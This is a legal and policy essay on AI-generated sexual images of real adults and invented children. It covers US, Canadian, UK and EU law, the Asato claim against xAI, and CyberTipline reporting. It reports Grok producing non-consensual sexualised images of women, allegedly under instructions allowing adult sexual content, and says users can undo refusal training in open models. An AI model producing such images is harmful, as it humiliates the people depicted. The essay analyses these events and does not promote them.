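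Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to hear his case, but the Court does not appear to have agreed. The case would have been a poor one for settling the law on AI, because his lawyers argued that courts should treat a hand-drawn cartoon differently from an AI-generated image.

The table shows how federal law treats the three kinds of image after these decisions.

| Image | Keeping it at home | Receiving it | Making it |
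|---|---|---|---|
| Real child in sexually explicit conduct | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Invented child, obscene | Protected in *Anderegg* | Crime | Crime under the statute, but the right to produce at home is untested on appeal |
| Invented child, not obscene | Protected | Protected | Protected |

### If keeping is protected, can asking be punished?

The government has a good argument that it can punish someone who asks a hosted AI service for an obscene image of an invented child. The user is asking a company to make the image and send it over the internet, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to extend the right to keep obscene material into a right to obtain it. If producing or receiving the image is a crime, the First Amendment does not protect the request for it.

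His best reply is that a right to keep something means little if every way of getting it is a crime. Justice Hugo Black made this argument in 1971, when the Court upheld a ban on importing obscene photographs. He predicted that *Stanley* would protect only a man who "writes salacious books in his attic, prints them in his basement" and reads them in his living room. The majority was willing to accept that result, so the reply probably fails for a hosted service.

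But the man in Black's example closely resembles someone who runs a local model. He types the prompt at home, his own computer makes the picture, and nobody else sees it. If the law punished him for the prompt but protected the file it produced, his crime would end the moment the picture appeared. However, *Stanley* refers to "mere possession", and making an image creates a new one, which he could send to anyone in seconds. Anderegg allegedly sent his to a child. Courts would probably have little sympathy for his claim to a right of private production on those facts, and a defendant who had shared nothing would be better placed to make it.

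Storage raises a similar problem. The radio station WTAQ reported on a Wisconsin state case in which a 20-year-old man pleaded not guilty to nine counts of possessing virtual child pornography after Amazon Photos supplied more than 13,000 files. His lawyer relied on the right to view obscene material at home. The prosecutor answered that the images were not confined to his home because of how they were stored. If courts accept that argument, *Anderegg* will protect few users of hosted image generators, since many of these services keep each picture in the user's online account.

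*Anderegg* does not protect an AI company, whatever the outcome. The right at issue is a person's right to possess obscene images at home, and a company that sends him one is distributing it. The First Amendment also restricts only the government, so a company may refuse prompts for images that a user could lawfully keep.

None of these cases involved a fake nude of a real adult, and such images usually aren't obscene. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely because sharing them invades the privacy of the person shown. A state that copied the English request offence would have to show that merely asking for a fake also invades that person's privacy. That would be difficult if the AI system refused and nobody saw an image.

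### Canada's exception for self-made material

Canada's Supreme Court has dealt more directly with how possessing material relates to creating it. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), it upheld a ban on possessing child pornography, which covered written stories and drawings as well as photographs, but read two exceptions into the law. One protects written or visual material that a person creates alone and keeps alone, exclusively for personal use. The other protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity, such as a teenage couple's pictures of themselves.

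The majority was worried about people's inner lives because, without the first exception, a teenager could commit a crime by writing a sexual story in a diary. The Court applied both exceptions to making material as well as possessing it, because a right to keep a diary would mean little if writing it were a crime. Anderegg wants American courts to reason the same way.

It is harder to say whether an AI-generated picture counts as self-made. Someone who draws with a pencil uses a manufactured tool but still creates the drawing alone, and a user could say the same of software he runs on his own computer, especially if he spent hours refining the result. But an image generator, unlike a pencil, supplies most of the detail, using what it learned from other people's pictures. The exception also exists to protect self-expression that poses little risk to children, such as a diary, and a realistic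 picture that others could mistake for a record of abuse fits that purpose poorly.

The exception is a poor fit for images made on a hosted service, even if the user is the creator, because the company's computers make the picture and usually store a copy, so the user may not be the only one holding it. A user who runs the model on his own computer has a stronger claim to the exception, as in the United States, but a Canadian court could reasonably decide that the judges in 2001 never meant to protect photorealistic images.

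### Request offences under the European Convention

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret it in line with the European Convention on Human Rights as far as possible. If they can't, the higher courts can declare the two incompatible, which leaves the Act in force until Parliament changes it.

Article 7 of the Convention forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted this to require that people be able to work out what is forbidden, with a lawyer's help if necessary. Section 66F, the English request offence, is reasonably clear when a man asks on a forum for a fake nude of a colleague, but much less clear when he prompts an AI system, because the request must be made to "persons".

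A conviction can be lawful even if the offence contains an unclear word, because courts have to settle its meaning in some defendant's case. In *SW v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights allowed English judges to abolish a husband's immunity from prosecution for raping his wife, because earlier rulings had made the change foreseeable. A British court could similarly treat a prompt to a hosted service as a request to the company that runs it, since a company is already a person in law. It could not safely treat the software itself as a person, because Article 7 forbids courts to extend a crime by analogy and a user reading the Act would have no reason to expect that interpretation.

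Article 8 protects private life, including sexual life, so a man prosecuted for a private prompt can argue that the state has interfered with his private life. But the woman in the picture has rights under the same article. In *Reklos and Davourlis v Greece* (2009), a clinic's photographer took pictures of a newborn baby without the parents' consent. The European Court found a violation even though nobody had published the pictures, because control over one's image includes being able to object to someone making it.

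*Söderman v Sweden* (2013) comes closer to a failed request. A man hid a camera in the bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter undressing. She found the camera, and her mother burned the film before anyone watched it. Swedish courts acquitted him because secret filming was not then a crime, and they awarded her no compensation. The European Court held that Sweden had failed to protect her private life. It did not require a criminal penalty, and a civil claim might have been enough.

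These cases give Parliament good grounds for punishing the creation of a fake nude, and some for punishing the request. The stepdaughter knew about the camera and had to live with what her stepfather had tried to do, but a woman may never learn that someone uploaded her photograph to a chatbot that refused the request. Punishing that user is probably still within Parliament's discretion, given the six-month maximum sentence, but the case for it depends more on deterrence than on harm to the woman.

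The Article 10 right to free expression matters most for art and satire. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007), an Austrian court had banned an exhibition from showing a painting of public figures in sexual poses, with faces taken from newspaper photographs and painted bodies. The European Court held by four votes to three that the ban violated Article 10, partly because nobody could have taken the scene for reality. That reasoning helps a satirist who asks for a photorealistic fake much less than it helps a cartoonist, whom section 66F doesn't cover anyway.

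The European Court has been far less tolerant of sexual images of children. In *Karttunen v Finland* (2011), an artist exhibited such images, taken from the internet, to criticise how easy they were to find. Finnish courts convicted her but imposed no punishment, and the European Court rejected her complaint. A company or campaigner who asks an AI system for CSAM to make a point should expect no more protection than she received.

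Section 66F requires the defendant to prove reasonable excuse, which could breach the presumption of innocence in Article 6. If a journalist tested a chatbot with a politician's photograph, and the magistrates thought it equally likely that she was or wasn't reporting, they would have to convict her.

The Convention does not ban reverse burdens outright. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court required states to keep them within reasonable limits, considering what is at stake for the accused. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this test in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004). It held that the law could require a man who was drunk in charge of a car to prove that he was unlikely to drive it. But in a case heard at the same time, it held that a man accused of belonging to a terrorist group, who faced up to ten years in prison, only had to raise enough evidence for his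 defence, and the prosecution then had to disprove that defence.

Section 66F looks closer to the drunk man's case. The prosecution still has to prove the rest of the offence, including the lack of consent, and the accused knows his own reasons better than anyone. The journalist has the best argument for the lighter burden, because the threat of conviction could discourage reporting that Article 10 protects. A court that agreed could read "prove" as requiring only some evidence of her purpose, such as an editor's email approving the test.

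### Is punishing a request punishing a thought?

A man commits no crime by picturing a colleague naked or describing the fantasy in a diary. Critics can argue that asking a chatbot for the image is little different if the chatbot refuses, because no image exists and the colleague is no worse off. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in *Free Speech Coalition* that "[t]he right to think is the beginning of freedom," which is the principle behind this objection.

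Supporters of a request offence can answer that he did more than think. He asked for a convincing picture of a real woman, without her consent, and only the company's safeguards stopped him from getting one. The law already punishes people who try to commit more serious crimes and fail. This argument seems right for a man who uploads her photograph and expects a result, but it is less persuasive for one who types something crude to see the chatbot refuse. Section 66F may cover both, so prosecutors would have to distinguish between them.

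The claim that there is no victim is weak for images of real people. A fake nude can humiliate a woman even if its maker never meant to share it, because it can get out when a phone is lost or a relationship ends. She also cannot check what he has done with it. The claim is stronger for images of an invented child, where supporters of criminal liability have to rely on wider harms.

One possible harm is that the images lead people to abuse children, but the research is inconclusive. A 2021 US Sentencing Commission report, cited by the Seventh Circuit, found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offence. That doesn't show that the images caused the conduct. In 2012 the Commission reported that most research had not found that viewing child pornography causes people to commit sex offences when other risk factors are absent. The offenders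 had mostly viewed images of real children, so the figures are even weaker evidence about AI-generated ones.

Opponents can also point to training data. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, a response to *Anderegg* from a child-protection group, stresses that image generators learn from existing pictures. If those pictures include records of abuse, the victims have an interest in what people make with the generators. Critics can reply that a prompt typed today does not add to abuse that happened before the model was trained. Not every model needs such images either, since Kale and colleagues showed that models can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. The argument is stronger when applied to future models. If people want more realistic images, somebody may train new models on real abuse to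 satisfy them, and that is the market *Osborne* allowed Ohio to attack. Nobody has yet put good evidence of this before a court.

Realistic fakes also take up investigators' time. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from the US National Association of Attorneys General. In the first half of 2025, the number passed 400,000. Not all of these reports concern new synthetic images, but when one does, an investigator may spend days looking for a child who doesn't exist instead of helping a real one.

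This is a strong reason to punish people who make or share realistic images, but it does not apply to refused prompts, which produce no image to investigate. Pfefferkorn warned that platforms would report AI-generated images whether or not the Constitution protected them, overloading a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year. Reports of refused prompts would add to that load. Supporters can reply that some of those prompts will lead police to people who are abusing real children, but how often that happens is unknown.

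## What suppliers must do to prevent unlawful use

In January 2026, when people were using Grok to undress women in pictures, X said that anyone who prompted it to make illegal content would face consequences. The women could fairly ask why the company whose software made the pictures should face none. British and EU lawmakers have since made suppliers liable as well as users, though they differ on what a supplier must have done wrong to be liable.

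The best argument for blaming the user is that he decides which woman to depict, provides her photograph and usually knows whether she agreed. The company receives only the photograph and an instruction, which could have come from the woman herself. Nobody prosecutes a camera maker for what a voyeur photographs. If the company were liable for every unlawful picture, it would also have good reason to refuse many lawful ones.

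Unlike a camera maker, which can't see each photograph before it is taken, the operator of a hosted model can check every prompt and change the system for all its users at once. X's restrictions on Grok in January quickly reduced the share of revealing images that Grok posted on X, which prosecuting users could not have done. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity and national borders still hinder the police in Grok cases. A law that relied on punishing users would therefore leave many victims without a remedy.

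A court can convict the user for asking and the supplier for failing to take precautions, so legislators did not have to choose between them. It is difficult to decide how many precautions to expect from a company that built its tool for another purpose.

### Tools for faking intimate images of adults

Section 66I of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating purported intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with six months for someone who uses the tool to make an image. Offenders sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as sex offenders.

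Under the section added by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the tool for that use. The prosecution doesn't have to prove what the supplier intended. An app advertised for undressing people meets this test even if its terms forbid using it without consent. An image model used mostly for birthday cards and product pictures probably doesn't, even if a few users generate nudes with it.

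A service like Grok in early January would be a closer case. A prosecutor could point out that the company knew about its new feature for altering photographs of real people and the huge number of requests to undress them, yet left the feature running. The company could answer that most people used the chatbot for other things. Section 66I can't apply to what happened that month because it was not yet in force.

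The definition of a generator does not depend on consent, so a service on which adult performers make synthetic nudes of themselves falls within the offence. To avoid liability, its operator must prove the defence of having taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A tool that can produce images only of invented adults is outside the offence, because the person in the picture must be real.

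Section 66I does not cover possession, so someone can keep a nudifier program on their laptop without committing this offence, as long as they don't adapt it or supply it to anyone. The House of Lords wanted a possession offence too, but the minister Sarah Jones told the Commons in April that the government's other measures would amount to "an effective ban on nudification tools", according to Hansard.

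British citizens and companies can commit the offence anywhere in the world. A foreign company is liable only for what it does in England and Wales. Selling access to a customer in Leeds arguably counts as supplying the tool there, but the police would still have to get the operator into court.

A website that hosts users' files, such as one for sharing AI models, does not commit the offence by storing a nudifier that a user uploaded, provided it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This exemption is of little use to a company running its own model, because users did not provide the model.

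### Tools for making child abuse images

Section 46A, which the same Act adds to the 2003 Act, deals with generators of child abuse images and differs from section 66I in most respects.

| | Section 66I | Section 46A |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Realistic fakes of real adults | Sexual images of children, including many drawings |
| Conduct | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | The same, and possessing |
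| Test | Whether a reasonable person would think the tool was for this use | Whether someone made or adapted the tool for this use |
| Main defence for a supplier | Took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | Did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was |
| Longest prison term | Three years | Five years |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force in late August 2026 |

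The copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* dated 25 August still marked section 46A as "prospective". Ministers have brought more of the Act into force since then, but it is unclear whether that includes section 46A.

A tool built to produce child abuse images has no lawful use for a supplier to protect, so it makes sense that there is no reasonable-steps defence. Someone who possesses or supplies the tool can instead prove ignorance. Someone who received it without asking also has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who made or adapted the tool has neither defence, although, as with section 66I, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* protects the intelligence services, Ofcom and people working to prevent or investigate crime.

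The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes the offence's intended targets as people who take an ordinary model, train it further on abuse images or pictures of one particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation found a single web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. In the factsheet, the government also promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

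The factsheet can't bind a court, but the wording of section 46A supports it. A company that builds a general-purpose model has not made it *for* creating abuse images, even if offenders can use it that way. That is probably still true if the company learns of the misuse and does nothing, though it might then be liable under the older law on making and distributing indecent images, depending on what it knew.

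Some peers wanted to close this gap with an amendment that would have required providers of general-purpose models to assess the risk of their models producing child abuse images, with penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. According to a note to the amendment, published by UK Parliament, these models could still produce such images, and the government had committed only to *allow* providers to assess the risk. Section 46A contains no duty to do so. On paper, the new generator offences therefore put more pressure on a mainstream AI company to prevent fake nudes of adults than to prevent sexual images of children. In practice, companies guard more strictly against sexual images of children, because every other law on the subject treats them more harshly.

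### What "all reasonable steps" could require

The Act does not list the steps a supplier must take. In October 2026 the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, non-statutory guidance for the police that courts need not follow. No court appears to have applied the defence yet, so its requirements for an AI company have to be inferred, partly from older laws with similar wording.

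In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop charged a customer the full price for washing powder that Tesco had advertised at a discount. The branch manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco because it had set up a proper system of supervision, and one manager's lapse did not show that the system was inadequate. On that approach, an AI company would not lose the defence just because one forbidden image got through. OpenAI's filters, which let through about one in 200 prompts written to defeat them, might well meet that standard.

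But the word "all" makes the defence harder to establish. A company that has taken many sensible precautions can still lose the defence by leaving out one that was cheap and obvious. For a hosted service, checking both the prompt and the finished picture is probably one of these, since large competitors already do it. A small company could argue that it can't afford the same staff or software, but that argument is weaker if its main product alters photographs of people.

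Filters can't detect whether the person shown has consented, so the simplest policy is to refuse every request for an intimate image of a real person. A supplier that wants to allow such images could require a live check that the customer is the person in the photograph. A box that customers tick to confirm permission would be poor evidence that the supplier prevents unlawful use, because dishonest customers will tick it too.

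The developer of a downloadable model has to take its precautions before release, by removing explicit pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, and testing how easily users can undo that training. Users usually can undo it, so a prosecutor might argue that the only reasonable step was not to publish the model. This argument seems to go too far for a general-purpose model, whose developer would usually win anyway on the earlier question of what the model was for. It is more persuasive against someone who publishes a version specialised in nudity.

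Testing would probably also count as a step to prevent unlawful use. The law firm RPC, in *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, advises companies to stress-test their safeguards vigorously and check their training data. A company can't easily argue that testing with images of adults was too legally risky, because it can use photographs of staff who consent.

How a company responds to known failures may matter more than any of this, because after the first reports it can no longer say the misuse was a surprise. A company that restricted a misused feature gradually, as X did with Grok, would now have to explain to a jury why it had not switched the feature off on the first day and why it fixed one product but not another.

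Because the supplier has the burden of proof, it also needs evidence of what it did and when. A person accused of requesting an image could challenge that burden as unfair, and so could a supplier, which could face a longer sentence. But a company knows far more about its own safeguards than a prosecutor does, which is a good reason to make it explain them.

### Directors and senior managers

If a company commits either generator offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director or similar officer, that person is also guilty and can go to prison. Consent means roughly that the officer knew about the offence and agreed to it, and connivance that the officer knew and ignored it. Neither covers a director who was merely careless, whereas British health and safety law also punishes a director whose neglect led to the company's offence. A chief executive who never asked whether the filters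 worked is therefore probably not liable under section 66I, but one who read the complaints and told the engineers to leave the feature alone could be.

A company can also be liable for a manager's crime. *Nattrass* was the leading case on this question as well. The Lords held that a branch manager was too junior for his acts to count as Tesco's own. For most crimes, prosecutors had to find a culprit near the top, which is difficult in a large company where many people share decisions. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023, and section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the change to every crime from 29 June 2026. An organisation is now guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

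A senior manager is someone with a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organisation, or in running it. The head of an image-generation division would probably qualify, but an engineer on the team would not. Section 250 adds little to section 66I, because a company can commit that offence directly by supplying the tool. It matters more for crimes that require a person's intention. If the head of the division makes fake nudes of well-known actresses to advertise the product, he commits the creation offence, and under section 250 so does the company. If he makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home, the company is not liable, because that has nothing to do with his authority at work.

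The rule also covers foreign companies. An organisation avoids liability only if all the conduct took place outside the UK and would not have been a crime if the organisation had done it itself.

### Regulating chatbots

The 2026 Act's provisions on AI services include a power to make regulations, but no offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Two law firm publications, Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, say the Act created such an offence, but they seem to describe an earlier version of the bill. The House of Lords voted for the offence on 18 March 2026. RPC explained at the time that the government preferred to regulate chatbots under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ministers then replaced the offence with the power to make regulations. According to Hansard, a peer complained in April that this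 was "entirely inadequate".

The power lets ministers amend almost any part of the 2023 Act to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit priority offences, which since June have included creating and requesting fake intimate images. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small part of what it does. Ministers could require such services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, as social networks must. They could also let Ofcom investigate and fine AI companies, and extend to them the duty to report child abuse material.

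None of this binds anyone until ministers make the regulations. When Sarah Jones told MPs that chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal content, she was describing how the government plans to use the power. The Act requires only a progress report by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the 2023 Act already covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content with each other, but not one that only writes its own answers in a private conversation. This is why Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's pictures but could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way. The consultation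 closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies that break the new duties could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Until then, a private image generator has no clear regulatory duty in the UK to prevent fake nudes, and section 66I is the main legal pressure on it to do so. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), the 2026 Act also introduces a duty for social networks to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for failing to comply.

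### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* attributes the ban on intimate deepfakes partly to an earlier scandal over Grok.

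Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out the test. A provider, meaning a company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, breaks the ban if either of these is true:

- The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate such material.
- The way it is designed, trained or presented to users makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

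The second condition covers general-purpose systems much more clearly than section 66I does. An English prosecutor must first show that a chatbot was supplied for making intimate images. An EU regulator can instead show that ordinary users can repeatedly get such images and that the safeguards are inadequate. English law puts the burden on the supplier to prove that it took all reasonable steps.

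The word "reproducible" should protect a provider whose system fails once in a way nobody can repeat. The reference to technical modification should help the developer of an open model that produces nudes only after someone has retrained it. It would help much less if the user could switch off a filter with a single setting. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Large hosted services already use both in some form.

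An edit does not count as manipulation if it does not further expose the intimate parts or alter any sexual activity shown. English law has a similar exclusion, but the EU wording deals better with photographs of people in underwear, because removing the underwear increases exposure. It is less clear whether the ban covers putting a clothed woman into a bikini, which is what many Grok users asked for. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

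The ban rarely applies to the person who types the prompt. A "deployer" (an organisation or person using an AI system) breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making such material, and the AI Act generally does not treat private, non-professional use as deployment. If a man at home makes a fake nude of a colleague, his country's criminal law determines whether he has committed an offence. National law may also excuse legitimate activities involving child abuse material. These can include authorised testing, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explanation by an international network of hotlines.

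The penalties are fines, not prison. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, but Jarovsky notes that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudifier business with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined no more than €70,000. That is a modest fine for the kind of company that most deserves to be penalized, though authorities can also act to take the system off the market.

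National authorities and the Commission's AI Office are responsible for enforcement, but many nudifier operators will be hard for either to reach. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but the Commission evidently expects to need help from larger companies. On the ban's first day, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding these apps. It used the Digital Services Act because the companies were not necessarily making nudifiers themselves.

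### Actions against xAI

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, is suing xAI without waiting for a prosecutor or a regulator to act. After she criticised Musk and Grok in public, users prompted the chatbot to make sexualised images of her. She says one video showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. She brought the claim in the High Court in London in June 2026, for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She is seeking damages and a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully.

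In July she also asked for a court order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her, according to The Next Web. Her lawyers argue that Grok could produce them because of how xAI built and trained it. According to her claim, internal instructions told the model to refuse to help with crime but also that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". If she can prove this, xAI will find it harder to blame the images solely on its users.

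xAI might argue that a fabricated picture reveals nothing private, because it isn't true. English courts have already rejected a similar argument. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that what matters is whether information is private in nature, and that a claimant need not establish whether it is true or false. Data protection law may suit the case even better, since it gives people rights over data about them and requires that data to be accurate.

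The order would be harder to obtain than damages. A judge has to word it precisely enough for xAI to know whether it is complying, and "permanent" is a demanding standard for software the company keeps replacing. To block images of one woman, Grok would have to recognise her, perhaps by comparing every uploaded face with a stored record of hers. That would mean analysing the faces of many people unconnected with the case. Refusing to sexualise any real person would be simpler and protect everyone else too, but a court may hesitate to order that much in one person's claim. Even if she won, she might have trouble enforcing an English order against an American company.

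By late July xAI had filed no defence, the court had set no hearing date, and no court had tested Asato's allegations. Even so, her claim has an advantage over the criminal offences because she does not have to identify the users who typed the prompts, or show that xAI supplied Grok for use as an image generator of a particular kind.

Besides the investigations by Ofcom and the European Commission, a criminal inquiry in Paris is examining whether Grok is connected with sexual images of children, according to The Next Web. The British government's December announcement mentioned no result from Ofcom's investigation. Apple also privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over non-consensual deepfakes. Losing access to iPhone users could cost a company more than many fines would, and Apple could remove an app without proving anything in court.

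## Keeping records of prompts and reporting users

In June 2026, police in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, arrested a 66-year-old man accused of using Grok to create sexual images of children. The investigation began with reports from xAI. Unlike Jess Asato in her claim against xAI, a prosecutor has to prove who typed the prompts, and often the only evidence is in the company's records. Those records also contain the private conversations of people who have committed no crime.

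### From a Grok account to a criminal charge

xAI's automated reports flagged 37 image files that someone had uploaded or shared through Grok between 15 and 25 April, according to WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026). They arrived as seven reports to the CyberTipline, the system NCMEC runs for suspected child sexual exploitation, and NCMEC forwarded them in May. Detectives traced the account's email address and internet connection to the man's home, as CBS News' *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images* recounts. On 5 June they searched it with a warrant. His phone was logged into the flagged Grok account, which contained several computer-generated files depicting minors.

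According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he appeared in court on 9 June on felony charges that include sexual abuse of children and possession of child pornography. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict by early December.

WPXI's headline calls the charges federal, but the county's district attorney brought them. The confusion may come from a federal lawsuit that the county had just filed against technology companies. The county's announcement of the arrest, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1562*, also mentions that lawsuit. Pennsylvania has had its own felony for AI-generated abuse material since December 2024, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Somerset County Man Charged with Having Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

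Anderegg's case also began with a CyberTipline report, from Meta. In both cases the company reported images, so the police knew what to look for when they searched. A report of a refused prompt would give them only the user's words and perhaps an uploaded photograph.

A report is also of little use if the police can't tell from it where the offence took place. More than half of xAI's reports in 2025 lacked enough information to establish this, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which lists eleven other companies with the same problem. NCMEC adds that xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026, and the Pennsylvania arrest is consistent with that.

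### What American companies must report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report to the CyberTipline once they have "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of a listed law (PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* reproduces the current text). The listed laws deal with child pornography (the term federal law still uses), child sex trafficking and enticing a minor into sexual activity. "Provider" includes companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, so it probably covers anyone who runs a hosted AI model.

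Under this law, a provider can be fined only for a knowing and wilful failure to report, so a company that should have noticed illegal material but didn't has not broken it. The law does not require providers to monitor users or scan for such material. The maximum fine for a first failure is $850,000 if the service has at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 if it has fewer.

It is less clear when an automatic flag gives a company actual knowledge. A match with a known abuse image is strong evidence, but a classifier's score for a new image is only an estimate. The company could argue that it lacked actual knowledge until an employee viewed the image.

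The current list omits section 1466A, the law on obscene images of minors that applies even if the child is invented. An earlier reporting law, quoted in OpenJurist's *42 USC 13032*, included it. The US Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* later rewrote the reporting duty.

That omission makes little difference for realistic images. Federal law defines child pornography to include a computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. The First Amendment may prevent a conviction if the child turns out not to exist, but a company can't tell from a convincing image whether the child is real, and an *apparent* violation is enough to require a report. It should therefore report realistic synthetic images. An obscene cartoon of an invented child falls outside the definition, so reporting one is voluntary.

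The law is less clear about whether providers must report refused text prompts. One of the listed laws punishes attempts and solicitation as well as completed crimes, so an explicit prompt could itself be an apparent violation. But the violation must be one that "involves child pornography", and a refused prompt produces no image. Providers may also report facts suggesting that such a crime "may be planned or imminent", but they don't have to. A refused prompt seems to fit this optional category better, although no court appears to have decided the point. If the user uploaded an abuse image with the prompt, the provider must report the upload.

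After sending a report, the company must preserve its contents for a year, along with any reasonably accessible data that could provide context. The period was 90 days until 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. Those 90 days could easily run out before investigators applied for a search warrant. In a Wisconsin case described in *United States v. Braun* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2025), Microsoft and Google sent their reports in September 2020. A state agent looked at the images in January 2021 and applied for a warrant in March.

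The provider decides what a report contains. It could send an image and an account name without the prompt, which would leave the police without the best evidence of what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies include the prompt and the sequence of any repeated attempts. It also recommends combining everything about one user into a single report instead of sending one for each file.

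### What AI companies report

OpenAI reports users for requests as well as uploads, but not for all fiction. If a user tries to make ChatGPT write a story that sexualises a child, OpenAI bans the account but reports the user only when apparent CSAM is involved, for example if he uploads an abuse image as part of a role play. This roughly follows section 2258A, which covers images and crimes against real children, not stories.

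When someone uses an OpenAI model through another company's app, OpenAI may not know the user's identity. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks developers to attach a stable identifier to each user's requests, and to first hash any email address or username, which turns it into a code that doesn't show the original. OpenAI can then tell a developer which user is breaking the rules, but police who want a name will usually have to ask the developer.

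OpenAI sent 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to the company's *Trust & transparency*. The number of offenders may not have grown at the same rate, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image. The totals also don't separate uploads, generated images and refused requests. The 2026 reports contained 126,226 pieces of content, an average of about one each. This suggests that most included a file, although some contain several and others may contain none.

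Anthropic publishes more detail. It sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matches with known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier for detecting new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. None of these categories is for requests to generate CSAM. One reason may be that, as Anthropic explained in 2025, its Claude models did not produce images or videos at the time.

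### What NCMEC's AI totals count

NCMEC initially counted 1.5 million reports involving generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse images while checking the data it used to train AI models. Those reports contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim.

The public misunderstood these figures for months. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traces the misunderstanding to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. A company might tick it for an AI-generated image, a text prompt or an old photograph in its training data. Companies sent 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon sent 380,000 of them and told Bloomberg that none involved AI-generated material. The half-year figure of more than 400,000 cited by the National Association of Attorneys General is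 therefore poor evidence that investigators are receiving huge numbers of synthetic images.

Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved CSAM. Amazon had set its matching software to flag too much rather than too little, which produced a high rate of false positives. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

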